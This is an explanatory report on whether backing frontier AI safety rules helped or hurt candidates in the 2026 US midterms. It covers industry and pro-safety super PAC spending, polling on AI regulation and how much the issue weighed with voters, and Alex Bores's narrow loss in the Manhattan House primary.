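# Is AI safety a vote-winning campaign issue or an electoral liability?

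## The question and the groups that bet money on an answer

AI safety became a campaign issue in the United States during the 2026 election cycle, which ended with the midterm elections of 3 November. Here it means a candidate's support for binding rules on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Such rules require developers to write safety plans, test their models and report dangerous incidents. Some politicians and donors thought this support wins votes, because the public distrusts AI and wants somebody to restrain the companies. Others thought they could defeat a candidate who backed such rules, and that the defeat would discourage other candidates from speaking up. Both sides put up tens of millions of dollars.

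Arguments about who was right tend to conflate three claims. The first is that voters favour regulating AI, which polls can measure fairly directly. The second is that the issue changes votes, which depends on its salience, meaning how much it weighs in a voter's choice. Plenty of people may want AI regulated and still vote on rent, abortion or party. The third is that fear of advanced AI is what moves people. Somebody who votes "against AI" may be angry about a data center near home, a threatened job or the power of Big Tech, and have no opinion about frontier models. A politician deciding whether it is safe to vote for a frontier AI law needs only the first claim to be true, plus some confidence about surviving the other side's spending. A politician who plans to build a campaign on the issue needs more of these claims to be true.

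Most of the money moved through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with a candidate. A super PAC must report its spending for or against a named candidate, called an independent expenditure, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). But according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, the nonprofits attached to these committees do not have to name their donors, and they can run ads about a candidate with very little disclosure if they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat".

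The policy at stake was preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Two attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws failed in 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order with the same aim, but New York enacted a frontier AI law anyway a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

That law is the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act). One of its two sponsors was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman whose run for Congress then became the most expensive test of the question. The law requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The legislature had passed a tougher version, but before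 signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to agree to amendments, which she signed the following March. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the changes removed a yearly independent audit, a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a section protecting whistleblowers. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

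### The crypto model

The AI industry adopted its way of fighting such laws from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, along with some of Fairshake's people. According to The Intercept (2026), Fairshake's funders were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two crypto companies in which the firm had invested, Coinbase and Ripple. Andreessen Horowitz later became the main funder of Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC. Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman in 2024, co-leads Leading the Future.

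The method starts with a fund large enough that politicians will notice it. Fairshake and its affiliates entered 2024 with over $85 million, well above the combined total for the National Rifle Association and the gun-control group Everytown, according to Fortune (2024).

Then the group picks a few critics and attacks them over other issues. In February 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million attacking the integrity of Katie Porter, a California congresswoman who had voted against pro-crypto bills and was running for the Senate. She lost the primary. BNN Bloomberg (2024) observed that Fairshake's ads almost never mentioned crypto, blockchain or the technology industry. The biggest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. According to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, a Fairshake affiliate spent $40.13 million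 to help the Republican Bernie Moreno unseat him. The Washington Times (2024) found that none of the ads for Moreno mentioned crypto.

Friendly candidates of both parties also get money, preferably those likely to win. Another affiliate gave more than $10 million each to the Senate campaigns of two Democrats, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan, as Newsio (2024) reported, and both won. Other members of Congress can infer how their stance on the industry might affect their own races. Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), and a major stablecoin bill that the industry wanted later became law.

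Fairshake's record probably overstates its influence somewhat. The pro-Israel lobby AIPAC also spent more than $1 million in a number of the same races, so it is hard to know how much credit Fairshake deserves. Its effect is easier to isolate in Ohio, where AIPAC did not spend against Brown, but Brown was a Democrat in a state that Trump carried easily.

This method does not depend on what voters think of crypto. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made the same point about AI money to Fortune (2026), saying that the companies may care less about pushing a particular law than about making an example of somebody for other politicians to see. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune (2026) that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry". In the same article, Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University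 of Texas, read the spending more modestly, as a way of electing people who already agree with the industry. A champion of AI safety could lose to a campaign of this kind even if no voter objected to AI safety.

The crypto groups' strategy might work for AI, because the AI network had an experienced operator and much of the same money, and Congress had not yet written its AI law. But most voters had no view on crypto, and they do have one on AI. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the rival network, told NOTUS that "AI is a broad, general-purpose technology that everyone has a view on." Where voters have a view, opponents can attack a candidate over the source of the money. In a North Carolina primary, Nida Allam criticized Representative Valerie Foushee because an AI-linked group was spending on Foushee's behalf. The group was Carson's own, which wants more regulation,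 but that did not win over Foushee's critics. Carson's objection seems right wherever voters find out who is paying, though in a primary that gets little attention they may never find out.

### Who paid, and what they believed about voters

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. FEC filings show $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai's (2026) investigation for the research group Bellingcat. By the spring of 2026, the network put its total, including affiliates, above $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Smaller donors include Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investor Ron Conway, who in 2024 had called Fairshake's support for Moreno "short sighted and stupid" and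 said he would stop giving to Fairshake. OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future. The group mostly passes its money on to Think Big, for Democratic races, and American Mission, for Republican ones. Each had received $20 million by the autumn of 2026.

The group wants a single national framework for AI, light enough not to slow development, in place of separate state laws. It supports the amended version of New York's RAISE Act, and Vlasto cites that support when he denies that the group is an enemy of state regulation. CNBC attributes the roughly $8 million that the network spent against Bores largely to his push for the stronger version.

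The network is betting that voters' hostility to AI is shallow and will pass. In NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, its spokesman Jesse Hunt said that the debate was "still in its infancy" and that people would hear more about how AI improves lives. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, is meant to speed this up. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) describes it promoting AI's economic benefits to voters. WIRED (2026) obtained sample scripts it gave social media influencers, in which a worried parent has just learned that China might win the AI race and take American jobs and children's data.

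Public First, the opposing network, is built around a nonprofit, Public First Action, which Carson runs and which said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. It finances three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated that both gifts are for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". According to Koltai's reading of the filings, Public First Action nevertheless sent $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values. It does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot tell whose money that was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million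 to Public First PAC.

The network's priorities include keeping the states' power to regulate AI, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring developers of advanced models to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. Carson would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law, so the dispute with Leading the Future is partly about what Congress would replace the state rules with.

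Carson's case that safety wins votes is less direct than it sounds. He holds that people of every political stripe see the dangers of powerful AI and want the government involved, but he conceded to NBC News that "AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind". He said voters worry about the cost of living, corruption and an economy that works for tech billionaires, and that these worries are "inseparable from AI". On this account, a candidate who has thought about AI gains when voters connect it to their own troubles. That may well be good politics, but it doesn't depend on voters being afraid of frontier models.

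Two smaller committees, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaign against politicians whom they tie to the AI industry. Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and the strategist Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI-industry employees and teachers' and professors' unions. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, both groups believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. They aim to use Fairshake's method against the industry by punishing a few politicians who take its money so that others will refuse it. Guardrails Alliance had only about $400,000 in the middle of the year, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Although the industry's side had the bigger fund, Gage counted only $27.9 million in spending from it by 6 November,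 compared with $44.4 million from the safety and populist PACs together.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, separately put $65 million into two super PACs active in state politics, the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. It wanted to counter what it regarded as a flood of burdensome state AI bills, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). A Meta-backed PAC spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for the legislature and for state comptroller. In California, Meta and Google supplied most of the money for another committee, California Leads, which spent $17 million backing moderate Democrats against more left-leaning ones. Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*, found that almost all the candidates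 favoured by the new tech-backed committees won. At least nine such Democrats are going to the state legislature. In one Assembly district, Ada Briceño, a labour leader with the state party's endorsement, led her closest Democratic rival in her own polling until interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him. Most of that money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Her rival won the seat. These contests set business-friendly moderates against union-backed progressives, so they are better evidence about money in little-watched races than about AI. Larsen is hard to assign to either side, because he also launched a super PAC that spent $3.3 million supporting Bores.

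### Ads about everything else

Early in 2026, both large networks ran ads that did not mention AI. Think Big praised two former members of Congress from Illinois for voting for the Affordable Care Act. American Mission presented Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". Jobs and Democracy spent about $1.6 million on Foushee in a district where people were already fighting over a proposed data center, but its ad was about immigration raids and Trump. Koltai later analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they still often left out AI, and that both networks were running ads for or against Trump depending on the audience.

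The Manhattan race was the big exception. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Think Big warned there of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. The Anthropic-backed side presented the RAISE Act as the reason to vote for Bores, according to Wieder in the *Los Angeles Times* report *'I got crushed'*.

Single-issue groups have long campaigned on whatever message they think will win the seat, even if it leaves out their real subject. Leading the Future had an obvious reason not to advertise its position, since most voters were sceptical of AI. Public First's silence on AI is harder to explain. It believed the public was on its side and had every reason to show it, yet it judged that immigration and Trump were better subjects. That is evidence against the claim that AI safety was changing many votes in the spring of 2026, but it is a poor guide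 to the autumn, when public opinion of AI had worsened further. By then the industry's backers were also avoiding close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Candidates were bolder than the networks. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats' paid ads took up AI or the power of tech companies. It found only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to campaign this way. It argues that so many campaigns must have tested the message first, but this is an inference about what they believed would work. In its breakdown, the most common theme tied Big Tech and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, while warnings about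 the dangers of AI itself were among the less common.

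## What polls and message tests say about voters

Most Americans want the government to restrain AI. Polls by news organisations and by advocacy groups of the left and right all show this, so the first of the three claims is well supported. The second is much harder to judge, because the share of voters who treat AI as a reason for their vote ranges from 1 percent to more than half, depending on how the pollster asks.

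### Support for AI rules

The best recent survey comes from AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, using a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of them said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Democrats were more likely to say it was developing too quickly (76 percent), but a majority of Republicans (54 percent) agreed.

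AP-NORC also asked adults how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. The parties barely differed on either aim. Only about half of adults rated technological innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Leading the Future's warnings about China therefore appeal to an aim that fewer adults rate highly than human control or worker protection.

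People can want human control of AI without supporting a particular law. A January 2025 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants AI regulated, tested a proposal closer to a frontier AI bill. The poll, conducted for the publication Transformer, asked about requiring safety measures and security standards for advanced models, along with approval from a government board before release. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, 73 percent were in favour, with identical support among Democrats and Republicans, and only 7 percent wanted no regulation. The proposal went well beyond the RAISE Act, which does not require developers to get approval before release. But the question bundled several measures together and described the board's job as guarding against "extreme risks", which gave people a reason to support the proposal without mentioning any drawbacks. I expect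 support would be lower if the question mentioned costs or delays.

*New Polling*, a later AI Policy Institute poll of contested seats, found 81 percent support for "regulatory guardrails" in toss-up House districts, with 8 percent preferring no regulation. Pollsters with other sympathies get similar results. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, surveyed voters on preemption three times in 2025, with samples of 1,000 to 2,000, and found large majorities in both parties against it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. One of the steepest rises was among voters under 30, who also use AI the most. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that by April 2026 voters thought, by 56 percent to 21 percent, that AI hurts job creation in the United States.

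The parties agree less when polls ask about pausing AI development. In October 2026, CNBC asked whether companies should pause advanced AI or keep developing it while Congress works on regulations. Nearly 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement chose to continue and 27 percent chose to pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). The option to continue also assumed that regulations were coming.

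Voters also express fear of advanced AI when pollsters ask about it directly. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. When the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research asked what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans, 69 percent expected mostly harm and 17 percent expected mostly benefits. These opinions may not be firm, though. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck that names no client, includes two questions about optimism. Pessimists led by 39 percent to 18 on AI's long-term impact on society, but optimists led by 44 to 41 on the "future development" of AI. A campaign therefore has some room to move opinion in either direction through its choice of words.

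### How much the issue weighs

Pollsters measure how much an issue matters to voters in three main ways. They can ask voters to name the most important issue, either in their own words or from a list. They can have voters rate many issues, then rank the issues by those ratings. Or they can ask whether a particular issue was a factor in their vote.

AI does worst when pollsters ask voters which issue matters most or what drove their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that 3 percent of voters in NBC News's October 2026 poll called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, while the largest group chose the cost of living. After the election, the Republican firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still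 wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But when Cygnal asked the same respondents which industries the Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Voters rank AI low among issues, but it is rising. Blue Rose ranked it 29th out of 39 issues in early 2026, though it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. It had probably climbed further by November, since the data center backlash grew over the summer. Even so, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey that EconoTimes covered the day before the election (*Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

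"Was it a factor" questions produce much bigger numbers than pick-one questions. Voters can say yes to as many issues as they like, and a yes doesn't mean that the issue could have changed their vote. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centers can truthfully call them a major factor in a vote that would have gone to the Democrats anyway. The pick-one question can understate an issue's influence because it leaves out voters' second and third reasons, which can matter in a close race.

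Mentioning AI in a question also seems to raise the level of concern people report. When Blue Rose asked about losing a job in the family within the next year, 52 percent were concerned. When it asked about losing a job to AI in the same period, 56 percent were. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because job losses caused by AI are a subset of all job losses. The gap is small, but it is a good reason to be wary of any poll that brings up AI before respondents do.

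### The 56 percent

In exit polls on 3 November 2026, 56 percent of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts who has co-written a frontier AI bill, pointed to this result and local votes against data centers when she called it "obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won". In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) described the exit polls as being about "AI and data centers".

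Both Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describe a narrower question, about AI data centers. Someone worried about a higher electricity bill would naturally have answered yes, but someone who fears uncontrollable AI and doesn't object to data centers had no obvious way to express that fear.

Corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war all ranked above data centers. In the ABC News Voter Poll, 34 percent of voters called the war "crucial", the highest rating, according to ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026). The 56 percent for data centers combines "crucial" and "major" responses, so the two figures cannot be compared directly. Sampling error should be small if the question went to a large part of the full national sample, which ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) puts at about 79,500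 respondents, but the question is limited in what it can show.

CBS found that most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, and concluded that the opposition had helped Democratic candidates. But in CNBC's October poll, 80 percent of Democrats opposed a data center nearby, compared with 63 percent of all voters, so some of the pattern CBS found must be Democrats voting for their own party. Most Republicans in the exit poll also opposed a local data center, and they still voted overwhelmingly Republican.

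Reason, a libertarian magazine that likes data centers, nevertheless argues that they mattered. It points out that 3 percent is a lot for an issue nobody would have named in 2024. It also says that people's main worry about data centers is the price of electricity, so some of those angry about them chose "cost of living" instead. That seems plausible, and it would mean that polls that let people pick only one issue understate this one. But it is poor support for the claim that voters fear frontier AI, since on this account they are worried about their bills.

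People who support AI development can still oppose a data center near them. The MAGA supporters who wanted AI development to continue opposed one within ten miles of home by 40 percent to 29. But Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School argued in the discussion Mills covered that wider anxieties about AI affect how people see data centers. Buchanan's focus groups are consistent with this, since participants called data centers "soulless" and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Some of the opposition is therefore probably about AI, but the exit poll can't show how much.

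### What a small group of voters is worth

A hypothetical example shows why salience matters more to a campaign than support. Suppose 3 percent of voters decide on AI alone, and they split 80 to 20 in favour of the candidate who backs regulation. That candidate gets 2.4 points from them and the opponent gets 0.6, a net gain of 1.8. It makes no difference whether 60 or 90 percent of the other voters agree with the policy, because they are voting on something else.

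The calculation assumes that the 3 percent would otherwise have split evenly. If they already leaned 65 to 35 towards the same candidate, they would have given her a 0.9-point lead without her mentioning AI, and the issue would add only another 0.9 points. With Cygnal's figure of 1 percent and an even initial split, the gain falls to 0.6 points. A gain of this size can decide a very close race but doesn't matter in most others. The calculation also leaves out any support the candidate loses when an opposing super PAC targets her as a warning to other candidates.

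### Which message persuades

Blue Rose has the best evidence that talking about AI can win votes. Between January 2025 and March 2026, it tested more than 1,000 social-media-style videos to measure how much each raised support for Democrats. Videos with what it calls AI-specific populism raised support more than videos on other topics.

The sample script in the deck, for example, predicts that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years and accuses corporations of planning to keep the profits. It then promises anyone who loses a job to AI a guaranteed new one, income protection up to $250,000, free health insurance and protection from losing their home, all paid for by the companies and billionaires who profit. A voter might well like this because of the health insurance, but the test measured responses to the whole package. It also took place in a survey, where no opponent could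 question the plan's cost.

Nothing in the script resembles a safety plan or an incident report. The deck also gives no result for a message about catastrophic risk, so we can't tell from it whether a warning about frontier models would do as well as a promise about jobs. Blue Rose's advice to politicians is rather discouraging for legislators who write AI safety laws. The firm complains that too many conversations about AI concern policy specifics, timelines and regulation, and adds, "To voters, this is missing the point." It thinks voters want to know who is looking out for them. Given a choice, 58 percent preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, and 20 percent preferred incentives for the companies to keep innovating. Trump voters also preferred helping workers, by 50 to 24.

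Similarly, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in the *Newsweek* discussion that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", but weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

The main warning against this kind of campaign is *Democrats' Techlash Trap*, by Dave Vorland, a former Biden administration defence official. He wrote it for Chamber of Progress, a trade group backed by tech companies. According to Saunders's summary in *AIPolitics 18*, Vorland argues that Democrats spent four years attacking technology companies and lost working-class voters and young men anyway. Vorland also cites David Shor of Blue Rose, who found in November 2025 that people liked the seven biggest tech companies much more than they liked "Big Tech". The companies' net favourability averaged +34, while "Big Tech" stood at -2.

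Both camps rely on the same pollster, and his results are compatible. A voter can like Amazon and also want protection if AI takes her job. The favourability numbers also have limited bearing on AI safety. They cover the seven companies usually called the Magnificent Seven, which do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and a candidate can support incident reporting without attacking companies that voters like.

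Another poll that Vorland uses may even help the safety side. In August 2024 the Democratic firm Slingshot Strategies asked voters what the Federal Trade Commission should work on. Data security ranked highest, with 87 percent support, while only 29 percent wanted the agency to sue Meta over Instagram and WhatsApp. Saunders cautions that the poll was commissioned partisan research. If its findings are right, voters prefer practical protection to punishing companies, and AI safety rules are easier to present as practical protection than a corporate break-up is.

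Strategists disagreed about data centers too. Shortly before the election, operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages opposing data centers were performing poorly, and Vorland later drew a similar conclusion from the Democrats' ads. After the election, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported on a Hart Research exit poll publicised by the advocacy group Climate Power, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. Both could be true, since voters may trust a party on an issue without being moved by its ads. Democrats had almost no advantage on AI as a whole in September, when AP-NORC found that 23 percent of adults trusted them more to handle it, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

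Private polls have done little to settle any of this. The two AI networks shared surveys of the Bores race that had very different results, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

People on both sides of the regulation fight now expect the issue to grow. The day after the midterms, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI was already "the number-one issue of the 2028 presidential election" (Lehane (2026), in *Special Edition*). Transformer published Trahan's essay in a series on the same race, next to its own poll with PF Global, headlined "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports a survey published by the Rainey Center in which 81 percent called it essential or important that 2028 candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation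 and job protection. But respondents can say they want a plan or a slowdown without giving anything up.

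## Two authors of AI safety laws run for Congress: Alex Bores and Scott Wiener

Alex Bores and Scott Wiener announced their campaigns for the House in the same week of October 2025. Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Wiener, a California state senator, had written two frontier AI bills, one of which had become law the month before. Both ran in safely Democratic districts. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* predicted that the industry's super PACs would go after both men, because beating two well-known advocates would warn off everybody else. Bores did become the industry's main target and lost by four points, while Wiener won.

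### The fight over Bores

New York's 12th District covers upper and midtown Manhattan. Jerry Nadler, a member of Congress since the 1990s, was retiring, and the winner of the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 was almost certain to replace him. Bores's three main rivals were Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman who had once worked for Nadler; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy with a large social media following; and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican who was running to remove Trump from office.

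AI safety donors across the country backed Bores from the first day, before any attack ad ran. Posts on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, asked readers to donate to him and Wiener, and many commenters said they were giving each man the $7,000 maximum. Bores raised $1.2 million in a day, apparently a record for a House candidate. By February three quarters of his donations had come from outside the state, many from wealthy AI safety advocates, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

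Leading the Future made Bores its first target. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, had spent $118,350 against him when Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* came out in January, and the network's total had reached $1.95 million by March. The network warned about a patchwork of state rules and attacked his past work at Palantir, a data company that has worked on immigration enforcement. Bores says he quit over the immigration work. Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the network's donors, but the attack suited a Democratic primary in Manhattan. In June another Think Big ad called Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The network didn't ask voters to oppose AI regulation in either the Palantir attack or the June ad, and the June ad only works on people who already distrust companies.

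Bores responded by campaigning against the people paying for the ads. In a debate on 4 June he called himself "terrifying to Trump’s megadonors". In one of his supporters' ads, a robotic voice claimed to be the super PAC built to destroy him, according to ABC News' *Democrats spar over big tech during debate for coveted congressional district* (2026). Another ad presented him as a champion of the working class.

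He also had a detailed AI platform. He wanted a national version of the RAISE Act with the independent safety testing that New York had dropped, talks with China and other countries developing AI, and contingency plans that included a kill switch. "I think this is the national message, period," he told Transformer. But the ads supporting him that ran during the debate were about rich donors and working people. Voters who liked those ads may have had no opinion about frontier models, so his share of the vote is weak evidence that fear of advanced AI influences voters.

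Bores's allies were slower to spend. The super PAC Dream NYC began running ads for him in February. All of its money up to the end of 2025 had come from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee. As of March, Transformer reported, groups favouring AI safeguards had spent only $602,208 on him, less than a third of what Leading the Future had spent against him. Public First then put in most of the money. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, also joined, citing "OpenAI’s threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation.

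### Counting the money

Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million against Bores. Published totals for the other side vary more. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending at roughly $13 million, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gave $19 million for all the pro-safety super PACs. Larsen had pledged about $3.5 million, which would cover more than half of the roughly $6 million difference, and smaller groups such as Dream NYC presumably account for most of the rest.

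Some counts are lower because reporters made them before the campaign ended. Six days before the vote, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, reported more than $10 million from groups partly funded by Anthropic, and listed Larsen's pledge separately. The $27 million figure combines the $19 million for Bores and the $8 million against him. Calling all of this AI company money is misleading, because some came from individuals and some from a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors.

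The $27 million also excludes the $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg's super PAC spent promoting Lasher. With that included, outside groups spent about $18 million attacking Bores or helping Lasher, and about $19 million helping Bores. These totals are so close that money alone doesn't explain the result well.

### Why Bores lost

Lasher won 41,940 votes (38.9 percent) and Bores won 37,637 (34.9 percent). Schlossberg came third with 10.9 percent. In his concession speech Bores said, "I didn’t get in this race to make a point about AI." He said some very powerful people had decided to make an example of him.

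NOTUS described the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. The attack could have decided the race, since Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, 2 percent of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. But any other influence on the race could also have decided it, including Bloomberg's money and Nadler's endorsement.

Two polls suggest that the ads hurt him. Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), conducted in late February and released by Bores's allies, found that 80 percent of likely primary voters had recently seen or heard at least a little about him, and that 56 percent described what they had heard as mostly negative. His favourable rating was 25 percent, the same as Lasher's, but his unfavourable rating was 19 percent to Lasher's 9. Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026), from mid-March,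 shows the same pattern, with 37 percent feeling positively about each man, but 17 percent feeling negatively about Bores and 6 percent about Lasher.

In both surveys, more voters had an opinion of Bores than of Lasher, and the entire difference was voters who disliked Bores. This weakens the claim that the attack helped him by making him known. Lasher is a reasonable comparison because he was also a state assemblyman and had not faced an $8 million campaign, but an imperfect one because Nadler had endorsed him on 9 February.

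The damage was mostly among older voters. In the Public Policy Polling survey, Bores led Lasher by 31 percent to 22 among voters aged 18 to 45, but trailed him by 10 percent to 19 among those over 65, who made up 40 percent of the sample. In each of these age groups, 58 percent said they had heard mostly negative things about Bores. Younger voters seem to have discounted the ads, or to have already liked what they knew of him. In late May, AARP (2026) polled Democrats aged 50 and over in the district and found Lasher ahead by 32 percent to 21. On election day, Bores did best in the younger neighbourhoods, while Lasher won many precincts on the Upper East Side, which was supposed to be Bores's home ground.

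Many of Bores's supporters think the attack backfired. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* quotes him as adding that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, which he took as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the loss.

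Polls show Bores rising, but results varied so much between pollsters that it is safer to compare each firm's polls only with its other polls. Schoen Cooperman polled for Leading the Future, and GQR's first survey was for Conway's campaign, as City & State's *Heard Around Town* (2026) reported. Emerson College Polling polled for a local television station. The figures are percentages of likely primary voters, except in the last row.

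| Pollster and dates (2026) | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman, 4–9 February | 9 | 8 | 23 | 16 |
| Schoen Cooperman, 22–25 February | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 |
| Public Policy Polling, 26–27 February | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| GQR, 25 February–2 March | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 |
| Hart Research Associates, 9–13 March | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 |
| Hart Research Associates, 6–9 May | 21 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
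| GQR, 12–14 May | 26 | 23 | 14 | 17 |
| Emerson College Polling, 16–17 May | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 |
| Result, 23 June | 34.9 | 38.9 | 10.9 | 6.1 |

Lasher rose about as much as Bores without being singled out for attack. GQR had Bores gaining 15 points between its two polls and Lasher gaining 12, while Hart had Bores gaining 2 and Lasher 6. Calvin's starting point is also shaky, because Bores's low standing did not end when the network got involved. He was still at 9 percent in early February, after weeks of attack ads.

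The backfire theory better explains how Bores's allies reacted. Larsen said he got involved because of the threats, and the attack made Bores a national figure whom other donors wanted to rescue. The extra money paid for a lot of advertising. If so, the attack lost Bores support among some voters but gained him support among donors, and nobody can say with confidence which effect was larger.

That help gave his opponents another argument. Lasher said in the June debate that Bores was telling only "half the story" about AI money, because Anthropic and a crypto billionaire were paying to elect him. Schlossberg told Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Leading the Future made the same charge, and its co-leader Josh Vlasto said the group had predicted from the start that Anthropic's side would spend millions on Bores.

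If this had badly damaged Bores, he should have lost ground to Lasher in the last weeks. But between Emerson's mid-May poll and the vote, Bores gained about 15 points and Lasher about 17, so the gap between them barely changed. The friendly ads ran at the same time and may have hidden some damage. Still, voters who objected to a billionaire's money also had reason to object to Lasher.

The simplest explanation is that AI had little effect on the result. Lasher had endorsements from Nadler, Bloomberg and Governor Hochul, for whom he had worked as policy director, and he comfortably won Nadler's old base on the Upper West Side. He was already the favourite on the betting site Polymarket in January, with a 47 percent chance to Bores's 31, though hardly anyone was betting. In an AARP poll, 49 percent of older Democrats chose threats to democracy as the most important issue in their vote. AI was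 not on the list, so we can't know how many would have picked it, but only 3 percent found no answer among the choices.

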